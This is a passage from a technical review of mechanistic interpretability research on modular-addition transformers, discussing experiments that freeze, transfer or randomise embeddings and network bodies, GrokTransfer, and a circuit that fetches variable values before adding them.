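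So an adder explains most of the successes and failures of these two bodies, and explains them better than the degree of the polynomial does. But this explanation was fitted to published results, so it is weaker than a prediction. Operations not in the table could test it. For instance, an addition body should be able to learn a³ + b², but should fail on (a + b)³ + a + b unless it has suitable frequencies.

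### Frozen embeddings

In the mirror runs, embeddings trained on addition helped with subtraction and vice versa, although the bodies trained on these tasks did not. Embeddings trained on multiplication hindered addition and subtraction, and embeddings trained on either of those hindered multiplication.

Furuta and colleagues also froze a random embedding. The networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the unembedding still developed a Fourier pattern. So a random embedding worked better for addition than one trained on multiplication.

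The reason is probably geometric. Random columns are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map in the body can place them on any circles. A trained embedding is mostly confined to the few directions its circles occupy. Addition and subtraction embeddings can share the same circles, but the circles for multiplication arrange residues in order of their discrete logarithms, and no linear map turns them into circles for addition.

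In the random-embedding runs, the embedding contained none of the 97 residues' positions, so the body had to store them all. The embedding therefore doesn't always hold everything specific to an input token, though it may usually do so. New tokens given to a body trained this way would have to match the original embedding columns much more closely than an ideal adder requires. A test of reuse should therefore start from a network whose embedding was trainable and contains clear circles.

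*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) is a later example of the reverse approach, moving embeddings from a small trained network into a larger new one.

### How new the new embeddings were

Furuta and colleagues used the same random seed for the original training and the training with part of the network frozen. If their code draws the embedding tables in the same way both times, the "new" embedding starts from the same random numbers as the old one.

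Those numbers matter because the starting weights largely determine which frequencies a network will use. Truong compared 32 seeds for each of his tasks and found that no two produced the same circuit. The average similarity was 0.18 to 0.20, near the level expected of unrelated spectra. New columns made with the same seed probably begin with the components that became dominant in the first training run, which would make the body easier to use, while a different seed would usually give them no initial bias towards the body's frequencies.

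This choice was a precaution, because a frozen part from one network may not fit the other parts of a second network if the two use different directions, even when both do the same computation. The precaution seems unnecessary when the body is frozen, since training can match the tables to whatever directions the body uses. It also makes the successful runs less like a real change of tokens, and it makes the failure on subtraction more surprising, because the tables probably had a head start.

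It is also unclear what the new tables contained, because Furuta and colleagues report no Fourier analysis of the tables they trained around a frozen body. For networks trained from scratch, they measure how many Fourier components of a table are more than half as large as the largest one, and how evenly each frequency is divided between sine and cosine. They could have applied both measures to the new tables.

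Such an analysis would be the best evidence on how the frozen bodies worked. If the networks reused the old circuit for addition, the frequencies in the new embedding and unembedding should be the old ones multiplied by one common factor. For multiplication, the old frequencies should appear after the residues are reordered by discrete logarithm. For 2a + b, according to the derivation above, the same table should contain two sets of waves, one at twice the frequency of the other. If none of these patterns appeared, the networks would have been using the frozen body in some other way.

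### Experiments since 2024

Jia's work comes closest to a follow-up. He let the transferred bodies train and changed the task to 2a + b, so his experiments don't isolate the effect of changing the tokens. They do include the most important combination, which keeps the old body and unembedding but replaces the embedding with a random one.

In one-layer networks, replacing the embedding with a random one slowed training only slightly. Networks that had to learn a new embedding took the 1,158 steps reported earlier, compared with 1,058 for networks that kept all three parts. A trainable one-layer network can therefore quickly learn to use a body with an unfamiliar embedding, provided that it keeps the old unembedding. This doesn't show that the new columns took up the old positions, because training on 2a + b would have changed the old embedding anyway.

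Adding a second layer changed the result. Every network with all three parts reached 95% accuracy, after an average of 158 steps, but only two of 12 with a new embedding did so within 10,000 steps. Jia concludes that the path through two layers depends on embeddings that match the body. Another possibility is that early updates damaged the trainable body, as may have happened in the one-layer runs with two random tables. Running the test with the body frozen would distinguish between these explanations.

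In two-layer networks that had kept all three parts, accuracy on the new task rose to 97.8% and later fell as low as 19.2%. When Jia restored the body's earlier weights, accuracy recovered to 65.5%. Restoring the earlier tables instead left it at 11.9%. Changes in the body therefore caused much of the loss, which is a good reason to freeze it in any test of whether the old circuit can work with new tokens.

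Jia also replaced the number tokens with images of handwritten digits, and the embedding table with a small image-processing network. After learning to add two digits modulo 10, the networks had to compute twice the first digit plus the second. Fresh networks took 575 steps on average to reach his target accuracy. Networks with the old body and old unembedding but a new image processor took 1,012 steps, so the old parts slowed learning. Networks that kept only the old image processor took 238 steps. Recognising the digits was probably the harder part of this task, and a trained body couldn't help with that.

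No published experiment appears to have added a second set of tokens for the same residues to a grokked addition network and trained it to use them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* studies whether a circuit formed during grokking helps a transformer take in new knowledge, but it uses language tasks that involve combining memorised facts rather than arithmetic. It finds that grokked and non-grokked models follow the same inference paths on familiar kinds of query.

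The frozen-body run in the experiment proposed earlier would fill this gap with little compute, since it trains only the new columns. Initializing those columns with a different seed would also remove the possible head start.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trains new embedding tables around a frozen, randomly initialized network, on tasks that include addition modulo 199. Furuta and colleagues didn't test this case, so their successes don't show how much depends on the frozen network having been trained.

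## A random network frozen and given trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas trained only a transformer's embedding and unembedding tables, kept the layers between them random and frozen, and got perfect accuracy on modular addition. Since those random layers had no learned circuit to reuse, this result is the main challenge to the view that success with frozen trained layers, like that of Furuta and colleagues, is evidence of reuse.

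### What the random networks learned

Zhong and Andreas used a transformer with two layers and a width of 1,024, meaning that each token's internal vector has 1,024 numbers. The frozen body had about 25 million weights. For addition modulo 199, the trainable parts (token embedding, position vectors and unembedding) come to about 413,000 numbers. (The paper's own count gives 99,328 for each token table, which fits a modulus of 97.)

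They trained on 95% of the 39,601 pairs and tested on the other 1,980. They also used three other tasks:

- Needle in a haystack: the network reads up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then one marker again. It has to output that marker's value.
- Decimal addition: the network adds two ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first.
- Parenthesis balancing: the network decides whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

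The table gives test accuracy, as the median of ten runs.

| Task | Random body, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random body, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

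At width 1,024, the frozen random networks did at least as well as the fully trained networks on every task. At width 16, they did worse on every task, with by far the largest gap on modular addition.

Training on 95% of the pairs makes the modular addition test fairly easy, because the training set contains most of the held-out pairs in the other order. A network that memorised the training sums and ignored order would get about 95% of the test pairs right.

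Other runs suggest that the random networks did more than that. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding and left the unembedding random, the network got 68.3% of the training sums right but only 1.2% of the test sums. Training only the unembedding gave 47.9% and 0.4%. Guessing would give 0.5%, so these networks memorised many sums but did not generalise to new pairs. The network generalised only when both the embedding and the unembedding were trained.

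### Circles in the new embeddings

The trained embeddings placed the residues on circles, as in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas also computed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, the two measures that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Both were 0.88, which they consider consistent with a Clock.

Only distance irrelevance clearly supports that reading, because the gradient symmetricity is closer to that of the Pizza network described earlier. The network may be a hybrid, or the measures may not carry over well to a two-layer network with a random body.

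Either way, training the tables can produce circles even around a body that has learned nothing.

### Why a random body can add

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A space of 1,024 dimensions contains many small subspaces, and in some of them the random body already computes something useful. Training the embedding moves the inputs into such a subspace, and the trained unembedding maps the results to answers.

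In the random network, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the embeddings, 63.6% after the first layer and 44.7% after the second. The figures for the fully trained network were 42.0%, 21.5% and 13.8%. The ten most variable coordinates accounted for about 3% in the random network, so the variance was concentrated in a few directions that combined many coordinates.

The Fourier algorithm suggests what the random body might be computing. The following sketch is a deduction, not a result from the paper, and it simplifies the network to one layer of neurons that square their inputs. If the embedding puts the residues on a circle, a neuron with random weights receives

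A cos(wa + φ) + B cos(wb + ψ),

where the random weights determine the strengths A and B and the angles φ and ψ. Squaring this produces, among other terms,

2AB cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ) = AB cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ) + AB cos(w(a−b) + φ − ψ).

Almost every random neuron therefore already produces a wave in a + b. Each wave has a random phase, but weighted sums of several waves can give cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and the unembedding can learn the weights.

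The neurons also produce waves that the unembedding has to cancel, such as the one in a − b. With several circles, the neurons also mix frequencies. Three circles give six coordinates for a and six for b, so there are 36 products of a coordinate of a and a coordinate of b. The unembedding needs only six combinations of these products, the cosine and sine of the sum on each circle, and has to cancel the other 30.

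All 36 products can have their own directions in a vector of 1,024 numbers, so a weighted sum can pick out the useful combinations, but in a vector of 16 numbers the products overlap. Training the body can avoid this problem by making it produce fewer unwanted products. This may be why a fully trained network can add at width 16 and a random one can't. The task itself needs few dimensions, since Zhong and Andreas point out that three copies of the Pizza algorithm fit in six.

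### Where random bodies fail

If frozen random networks succeed by using low-dimensional subspaces, they should fail on tasks that need many dimensions. Zhong and Andreas tested this prediction in three ways.

In the first test, networks of width 128 had to memorise a random value for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. The fully trained network got 80.5% of the pairs right, and the network with a frozen random body got 4.5%. The frozen network also stored less information per trainable parameter, 0.4 bits compared with 2.9.

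They then trained the tables of random networks of width 512 to imitate other, smaller random networks. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 32. For comparison, the five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network take up ten directions.

Language was also difficult for random networks. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters performed about as well as a fully trained network of width 32 with 0.7 million. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense together.

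Modular addition is therefore close to the best case for a random body. The task needs few dimensions, and the only facts to memorise are the positions of the residues, which the embedding tables can store.

In theory, a wide enough random body can do much more. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, study transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. They prove that a random body with H heads and L layers can, with probability 1, exactly reproduce any smaller transformer with the same numbers of heads and layers if it has the right embedding. For H of at least 2, a sufficient width is

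2H(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) · d + H^L · n,

where n is the width of the smaller transformer and d the size of each of its heads. For a one-layer transformer with four heads of size 32 and a width of 128, this comes to 768. For two layers it is already 3,328.

The theorem doesn't cover MLPs with ReLU, such as the one in Nanda and colleagues' network. It also shows only that a suitable embedding exists, and training may not find it. On a task that required three look-ups in a row, where guessing gives 20% accuracy, Liu, Andoni and Hsu got 32.6% from random attention-only bodies and 99.5% from a fully trained network. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation, two standard components that stabilise training, raised the random bodies' accuracy to 92.6%.

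### What a trained body has to beat

A frozen trained body's success can be attributed to its circuit only if it does better than a random body of the same size. For example, it could work at a width where the random body fails, or need fewer examples or training steps. The published results on modular addition can't be compared directly, because the random bodies were tested under much easier conditions.

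| | Zhong and Andreas | Furuta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen body | Random, two layers | Trained, one layer |
| Width | 1,024 | 128 |
| Modulus | 199 | 97 |
| Trainable numbers | About 413,000 | About 25,000 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 95% | 30% in the main experiments |

Furuta and colleagues' addition body may well have done something that a random body couldn't do at that width with so little data, but nobody seems to have tested a random body under those conditions. Zhong and Andreas report intermediate widths for their other three tasks, but not for modular addition. In the sketch above, five circles would produce 100 products of a coordinate of a and a coordinate of b. These products barely fit into 128 dimensions, so it is hard to guess whether a random body would succeed.

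The frozen subtraction body's failure doesn't show that a random body would also fail, because a random body might do better than one trained on the wrong task, as a random frozen embedding did.

Keeping the old unembedding frozen would probably make the test much more demanding, and this is possible whenever only the input tokens change. Zhong and Andreas' random body reached only 1.2% accuracy with a frozen unembedding, whereas a trained body would reach perfect accuracy with a copy of its old embedding. But their unembedding was also random. A trained unembedding already has its answers on circles, which could help a random body. The experiment proposed earlier therefore also needs a control that combines a frozen random body with the frozen old unembedding.

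Trained and random bodies can differ even when they reach the same accuracy. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and MLP layers (the body) of the language model GPT-2 and trained the input and output layers, the position vectors and the layer normalisation. One task was to compute the XOR of two five-bit strings, which is addition modulo 2 for each pair of bits. The language-trained body and a random body both reached 100% accuracy, but Lu and colleagues report that pretrained bodies needed fewer training steps than random ones. On a harder task, recalling long strings of bits, the language-trained body reached 100% and the random one 75.8%.

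Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, froze six layers of a much larger model, the language model Gemma 4 31B, and trained a thin layer on each side to add binary numbers. The network got 20.9% of the bits wrong, compared with 38% for a frozen random transformer of the same width and 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, with only two or three runs per frozen network, but it is the right comparison for this question.

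### Bodies trained on brackets and copying

A trained body can also help after its embeddings are removed, if all its weights can be trained further. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), by Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, tests this mostly with two-layer transformers of width 16, the width at which Zhong and Andreas' random bodies did poorly.

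Shinnick and colleagues trained each network on one kind of procedural data (sequences that a simple program can generate), such as nested brackets, copying a sequence, removing repeated tokens, or a cellular automaton (a row of bits that changes by a fixed rule). They then trained the whole network on a different task. When the two vocabularies didn't match, they reset every token embedding to the average of the old ones, so all the tokens started with the same embedding.

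In other runs, they transferred only the attention layers or only the MLP layers, with random weights everywhere else. The table shows some of the results as mean accuracy over ten runs.

| New task | First trained on | From scratch | Whole network | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Copying | 11.3% | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Needle in a haystack | Brackets, 4 kinds | 11.3% | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
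| Five-digit addition | Removing repeats | 59.1% | 53.4% | 81.1% | 59.6% |
| Five-digit addition | Brackets, 16 kinds | 59.1% | 87.8% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Ten-digit addition, reversed | Cellular automaton | 76.4% | 91.1% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Sorting | Removing repeats | 82.7% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 73.5% |

Transferring only the attention layers from a network trained on copying was enough to solve the haystack task almost perfectly, while transferring the whole network gave only 18.8%. Both tasks involve finding an earlier token, which is what attention does. The trained MLPs or the old embeddings apparently reduced performance.

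For reversed addition, Shinnick and colleagues point to the MLP layers, which usually did better than the attention layers. But the MLP layers alone never beat training from scratch, reaching 74.4% at best, so they seem to have been less harmful than the attention layers rather than helpful. Results on this task varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 23 points for networks trained from scratch.

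In both rows with nested brackets, the whole network helped a great deal but neither part helped by itself, so testing the parts separately would have missed the benefit. The same could happen with a modular addition network, whose circuit uses both attention and the MLP.

In the best transfer for each task, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer to see how much of the benefit came from the size of the weights.

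| Task | Trained weights | Shuffled weights | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 98.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| Five-digit addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Ten-digit addition, reversed | 90.1% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 82.7% |

The haystack and five-digit addition tasks lost almost all of the benefit, so the arrangement of the weights mattered for those tasks. The sorting task kept about 70% of the benefit, so most of its benefit came from the scale of the weights.

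*Procedural Pretraining*, a longer study by the same group, adds a control that shuffles the training sequences instead, which keeps the tokens but destroys the pattern produced by the rule. The benefit disappeared, with accuracy at 10.3% on the haystack task and 52.0% on five-digit addition. The study also found that transferring only the three attention heads with the most concentrated attention worked at least as well as transferring all eight. Forcing three heads of a fresh network to concentrate their attention did not have the same effect.

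The group also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on procedural data, then gave them random token embeddings before training them on text or code. The largest model matched ordinary training with 66% of the usual amount of web text. In the smaller models where the group transferred attention and MLP layers separately, the attention layers helped more with pure code and the MLP layers helped more with natural language.

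These studies are good evidence that a trained body can be useful for new tokens, but much weaker evidence about the modular addition circuit. Their addition tasks are decimal, so the network has to produce several digits and keep track of carries, and none of the bodies had learned to add beforehand. All the weights could also change afterwards, so the results can't show whether the old computation remained or only gave training a better starting point.

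They also do not isolate how much changing the tokens hurts performance. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) avoids the change by building its procedural task from the language model's own vocabulary, so the embeddings can carry over without a reset. Training the same model once with the old embeddings and once with reset ones would measure that effect directly.

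## Trained embeddings moved into a new network

The opposite swap keeps a trained embedding and replaces the rest of the network. If the new network then learns modular addition quickly, most of the original training time probably went into finding the embedding. The main study of this kind is *Let Me Grok for You*, by Xu, Ni and colleagues, who moved embeddings from a tiny network into much larger ones, a method they call GrokTransfer.

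### Four fixed encodings compared

Before moving any embeddings, Xu and colleagues tested how much the encoding of the input numbers matters. They trained a fully connected network (one without attention) on 25% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with the numbers in one of four fixed encodings.

| Encoding | What stands for the number a | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 113 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at position a | Long delay, then a sudden jump |
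| Binary | The seven binary digits of a | Steady progress |
| Fourier | Cosine and sine of a's angle at seven frequencies | Perfect, at the same time as memorisation |
| GPT | A vector of 128 numbers from an OpenAI text-embedding model | Long delay, then a sudden jump |

They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and initial weight scale separately for each encoding, so a poor choice of these settings is unlikely to explain the delays.

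The one-hot encoding contains no information about a number's value. Multiplying it by the first weight matrix selects part of that matrix, so the first layer acts as a learned embedding, and the network still has to learn the circles during training. The Fourier encoding supplies the circles, and the delay disappears. Its frequencies were the first seven primes, so a new body can evidently learn to add using circles that were fixed before training.

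The binary encoding, which reflects the ordinary order of the numbers, helped with addition but did not remove the delay for multiplication. This would be expected if multiplication needs the residues ordered by their discrete logarithms. The GPT embeddings contain general information about numbers, but apparently not in a form that helps with addition modulo 113.

*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a fully connected network given a and b as plain numbers. The network generalised on addition without a delay but failed on multiplication. With a trainable embedding, it learned both tasks, but only after a delay. The paper concludes that embedding layers are central to grokking.

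The network with one-hot inputs has no separate embedding layer either, yet it generalises late. So the important difference seems to be whether the input already contains useful information about the numbers' values. If it doesn't, training has to find that information, either in an embedding table or in the first layer of the body. Furuta and colleagues' networks with frozen random embeddings have to learn it in the first layer.

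### How GrokTransfer works

For modular addition, Xu and colleagues first train a small network with 16 hidden neurons and an embedding of only four numbers per token. Its embedding table, A, has 113 rows and four columns. The large fully connected network needs 128 numbers per token, so they multiply A by a random matrix B with four rows and 128 columns:

new embedding = A · B.

The body and unembedding of the large network start from random weights. Training then updates all the weights, including A and B. The embedding has 964 trainable parameters instead of the usual 14,464, and all the token vectors stay within a four-dimensional subspace.

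If the small network places the residues on circles, four numbers are enough to describe two circles. With frequencies 1 and 31, for example, and both circles at strength 1, the right answer scores about 0.19 higher than the best wrong answer, compared with 0.0015 higher on a single circle.

With the transferred embedding, the large network improved steadily on unseen pairs and almost completely avoided the delay it showed when trained from scratch. The same was true for modular multiplication. The large network also became more accurate than the small one that supplied its embedding.

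The method worked even when the large network was a transformer with eight layers and a width of 512. Xu and colleagues took the embedding from a small fully connected network as soon as that network reached 30% accuracy on unseen pairs. The transformer then needed roughly 1,000 epochs to generalise, compared with roughly 10,000 from scratch. Total computing time fell by a factor of about five, from 393 seconds to 74, including three seconds for the small network.

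With GrokTransfer, a two-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs 46 epochs after reaching 95% on the training pairs. The gap was 1,119 epochs with GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient.

### How long the small network has to train

The speed-up probably depended on what the small network had learned, and not only on the embedding's four-dimensional form, which leaves less room for memorisation. In an ablation, Xu and colleagues took embeddings from the small network at eight points between epoch 100 and epoch 2,000 and trained a large network with each for 10,000 epochs. All eight had the same form, but the large network did better the more accurate the small one had become. It reached near-perfect accuracy with little delay only if the small network had already grokked.

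The 30% accuracy in the transformer experiment shows that the small network doesn't have to solve the task well. Xu and colleagues explain why with a simpler problem, in which each input has 80,000 numbers and the label is the product of two of them. They prove that a network with three neurons can't classify more than 75% of these inputs correctly, but in their experiments the three neurons still learned to pick out the two relevant numbers. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about noise and initial weights, a large network that receives the outputs of such neurons will classify almost every new input correctly after a single training step.

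Similarly, a small addition network may learn good embeddings for the residues before the rest of the network can use them reliably.

These results show that a good embedding is enough to remove most of the delay, but transferring other parts of a trained network might also work. AlquBoj and colleagues mention preliminary trials in which transferring other layers of a fully connected network seemed to have similar benefits.

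### Embeddings moved to longer sums

A year earlier, in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2024) moved embeddings between tasks instead of between networks of different sizes. They trained a two-layer transformer on sums of two numbers modulo 97, froze its embedding, and trained a new body and output layer on sums of three or four numbers. They did the same for products.

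They argue that this should work, starting from a theorem that a function of several variables can be written as an outer function applied to a sum of inner functions, one for each variable. For modular addition, they show that the same inner and outer functions work for any number of terms. On a circle, the angle of a + b + c is the sum of the three angles, so longer sums can use the same positions. The body has to change for three terms, because it needs products of three coordinates instead of two.

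The table shows how many training steps the networks took to exceed 99% accuracy on unseen examples. The percentages are the average final accuracy of the networks that started with a random embedding.

| Task | Training examples | Random embedding | Transferred embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 10,000 | Never (32%) | 29,491 |
| a + b + c | 100,000 | 22,186 (75%) | 3,039 |
| a + b + c | 300,000 | 42,018 (81%) | 10,303 |
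| a × b × c | 10,000 | Never (26%) | 11,867 |
| a × b × c | 100,000 | Never (55%) | 1,087 |
| a × b × c | 300,000 | 36,852 (79%) | 2,591 |
| a + b + c + d | 100,000 | Never (64%) | 3,559 |
| a × b × c × d | 100,000 | Never (67%) | 1,737 |

"Never" means not within 100,000 steps. Where the table gives both a step count and a low average accuracy, the step count presumably comes only from the runs that succeeded.

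The first row is the most striking. With the transferred embedding, 10,000 examples were enough, which is about 1% of the 912,673 possible sums of three numbers.

The individual numbers are much less reliable than the overall pattern. The standard deviation for the 3,039 steps is 5,478, and training took longer with 300,000 examples than with 100,000, for no obvious reason. The counts also leave out the steps spent learning the original embedding. Park and colleagues report an average of 27,167 steps for two-term addition in one table and 11,647 in another, for what appears to be the same set-up. Adding either figure shrinks or eliminates the saving for three-term sums with 100,000 examples. The comparison still helps show how much of what the network must learn is already in the embedding, even if the method doesn't save computing time overall.

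In one experiment directly relevant to new tokens, they again transferred the embedding for all 97 numbers, but trained on three-term sums containing only the numbers from 0 to 79. The network still exceeded 99% accuracy, after 61,034 steps for addition and 10,679 for multiplication, while networks with random embeddings ended below 30%.

The test used 100,000 random sums. If these came from all 97 numbers, as the experiment's purpose suggests, about 44% contained at least one number that had never appeared in the new body's training. The body could still handle those numbers because their embedding columns were already on the same circles as those of the other 80. This is good evidence that a body can learn to use positions on a circle in general, not just the tokens it was trained on.

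Park and colleagues also added tokens for unknowns, in problems such as "2 + A = 5 and A + 4 = B, what is B?" They kept the old columns for the numbers and gave the new symbols their own trainable columns. With 50,000 examples of the addition problems, the network took 3,075 steps to pass 99% accuracy, which it never did without the old columns.

### Which part takes the time

GrokTransfer suggests that learning the embedding is slow and learning the rest is fast. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) splits networks at a different point, between the final matrix, called the readout, and everything before it, called the representation. In a transformer, the readout is the unembedding.

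To measure the representation, they group a network's last hidden activity by the correct answer and project it randomly into fewer and fewer dimensions. They look for the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the groups for two different answers about half the time. A lower number means the network has separated the answers better.

In networks that grokked, the number fell gradually throughout training. For modular addition and two other tasks, roughly 20 to 80% of the fall on training examples and 5 to 50% of the fall on unseen examples came before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. The readout adapted faster, but in directions that mainly suited the training examples. Chou and colleagues conclude that a network generalises late because its representation improves more slowly than its readout fits the training data.

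So the slow part comes before the unembedding. This study doesn't show whether the slow part is the embedding or the body, because the representation includes both. GrokTransfer does separate them. Once the large transformer had a good embedding, it learned everything else in about a tenth of the usual number of epochs.

Park and colleagues also tried the reverse. They froze the body, trained new parts on either side of it, and found savings of a similar size, so the embedding isn't necessarily the slow part. These runs used 5,000 of the 9,409 pairs.

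| New task | Task that trained the frozen body | Steps from scratch | Steps with the frozen body |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | a + b | 20,367 | 3,939 |
| a + b | a × b | 11,647 | 1,087 |
| a − b | a ÷ b | 38,879 | 2,115 |
| a ÷ b | a − b | 35,543 | 4,115 |
| (a + b)³ | a + b | Never (77%) | 479 |

In the first four rows, the frozen body reduced the number of steps by 81% to 95%. These figures also vary a lot between runs, but every row shows a large improvement.

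The last three rows seem to contradict Furuta and colleagues, whose subtraction bodies were usually useless and whose addition bodies never learned (a + b)³. But Park and colleagues used a different network, with two layers and a trainable output part they describe as an MLP. An MLP can group sums with the same cube more easily than a plain unembedding can. The success on (a + b)³ may be partly due to the new output part, so it is weaker evidence of what the frozen body can do.

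If either a trained embedding or a trained body removes most of the delay, each can be learned quickly once the other is in place. The slow step may be finding circles that both parts can use. AlquBoj and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make this step slow. The first layer multiplies the embedding by its weights, so the gradient for each depends on the current values of the other. While both are close to random, these gradients provide little useful direction.

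They also point out that a token's column receives a gradient only when the token is in the current batch, while weight decay shrinks the column at every step. In their experiments with small batches, networks generalised sooner when all the tokens appeared about equally often in the training set, and failed to generalise when the token frequencies were skewed. This can't fully explain late generalisation, because Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every update and their network still grokked. But it is a good reason to make sure every new token appears in enough training sums.

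### What this implies for new tokens

None of these four studies added new number tokens to a network while keeping its body and its old answers, so the rest of this section is inference.

If finding the circles is the slow step, a kept body saves time mainly by guiding the new embedding columns onto the circles it already uses. Without that guidance, it would save only the time needed to train a body once the circles are known. In the large transformer of Xu and colleagues, that was at most about 1,000 of 10,000 epochs, or 10%. The frozen bodies of Park and colleagues saved far more, so they probably did guide the new embeddings, although the two networks are too different for an exact comparison.

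The old unembedding can also guide training, because it turns only certain frequencies into answers. This may be why Jia's networks learned much faster when they kept only the unembedding.

The amount of guidance should also depend on which sums the new tokens appear in. In an ideal adder with its old unembedding, if a new token is off by some angle on one circle, its sum with any old token is off by the same angle. Every such sum therefore pulls the new token towards its correct position.

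If both tokens in a sum are new, their errors add, and the pull on one token depends on the error of the other. With random starting angles, most of these pulls cancel. For a token that appears in 58 sums, as in a training set with 30% of the pairs at p = 97, the combined pull at the start would be roughly eight times weaker than if its partners were old tokens. The pull would grow as the tokens' angles became consistent with one another, but the tokens could still all end up half a turn away from their correct positions.

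An experimenter could test this by training one set of new tokens only in sums with old tokens and another set only in sums with each other, with the body frozen and the same number of examples per token. If the old circuit guides the new columns as described here, the network should learn the first set much faster, and without the half turns.

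## Tokens whose values are assigned within the sequence

In the experiments so far, a number token usually kept one value throughout training, so its embedding column could store that value. But a letter in algebra can be 17 in one problem and 42 in the next, so its embedding column can't store the value's position on a circle. The network has to find the value in the rest of the sequence.

In two experiments, small transformers trained on problems of this kind learn different solutions. In one, each sequence gives the letters' values as numbers, and the network looks up those numbers and adds them with the circuit it uses for ordinary sums. In the other, each sequence contains only equations between letters, and the network learns rules that don't involve numbers.

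### Fetching a number and adding it

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a transformer to add modulo 59 when either number, or both, could be replaced by one of 12 letters. Leaving out the padding, a sequence might be

c 8 f 20 a 51 + f 45 =

Here f is 20, so the answer is 6, the remainder when 65 is divided by 59. The assignments and padding fill the first 12 positions, followed by the plus sign, the two operands and the equals sign. The padding is random, so the network cannot rely on an assignment always being in the same place.

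The network has two layers with one attention head each, a width of 128, and a single MLP of 512 neurons in the second layer. It fetches the value of f with a modified induction head. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the sequence and A appears again, the head finds the earlier B and copies it. This takes two layers because the head in the first layer has to mark each token with the token before it, so that the head in the second can search for the token marked A.

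In the example, the network works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter just before it and copies a mark for that letter. The number 20 now carries the mark for f.
2. In the same layer, the equals sign attends to the two operands, so it also picks up the mark for f.
3. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose mark matches its own, which is 20, and to the operand 45.
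4. The second head's output matrices copy both numbers to the equals sign, where their vectors are added together.
5. The MLP and the unembedding turn this vector into the answer 6.

The number the head finds goes into the MLP for a further calculation, whereas an ordinary induction head would output that number. If both operands are already numbers, the second head attends to them where they are, and the last two steps stay the same.

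In the first step, numbers attend strongly to letters, and nearer positions generally get higher attention scores than distant ones. Together, these patterns are enough to pick out the right letter because the sequence format never puts a letter two places before a number.

The idea that networks fetch and calculate in separate steps is older. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) searched LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model, for components that copy a variable's value to the end of an arithmetic expression. It looked for components that behaved the same way for any operation, as a circuit that only fetches a value should.

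### Evidence for a shared adder

Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors that reach the MLP at the equals sign in different sequences. In matched pairs, both sequences contain the same sum, written with letters in one and with plain numbers in the other. In mismatched pairs, the sums differ. The vectors from matched pairs had a high cosine similarity, as expected if the MLP receives the same input whether or not the sum contains letters.

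They also tested what this input consists of. They passed the embedding of each of the two numbers separately through the second head's output matrices and added the results. The sum's cosine similarity with the vector that actually reached the MLP was very close to 1, but much lower when they shuffled the operands at random.

These comparisons are good evidence of a shared circuit, because this network has only one MLP and an MLP always gives the same output for the same input. If sums with and without letters give the MLP nearly identical vectors, the same neurons must respond in nearly the same way. A separate circuit for adding letters would have to depend on the small remaining differences. Removing or copying groups of neurons would test that possibility, but the paper reports no such experiment.

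Two further results show that the adding happens in the MLP. Linear probes could read the network's answer from the activity after the MLP but not before it. Exoo and colleagues then isolated the circuit, leaving out the first layer and all the attention patterns. They supplied the embeddings of two numbers directly to the second head's output matrices, the MLP and the unembedding. This part of the network alone was correct on all but two of the 3,481 pairs of numbers (99.94%).

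The MLP appears to use the Fourier algorithm, because the inputs to its neurons closely match the sums of two waves found in other modular addition networks. Exoo and colleagues plot a neuron with frequency 11 as an example. Because the attention head only adds the two vectors, the circuit resembles the Pizza more than the Clock. It is also similar to the symmetric adder discussed earlier, so it probably couldn't compute 2a + b unless the attention weights changed.

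### Sums and positions left out of training

Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the number pairs out of the training data in every form. If they left out 1 + 3, the network never saw c + 3 with c equal to 1, or 1 + c with c equal to 3. It still answered 99.4% of a test set of such sums correctly.

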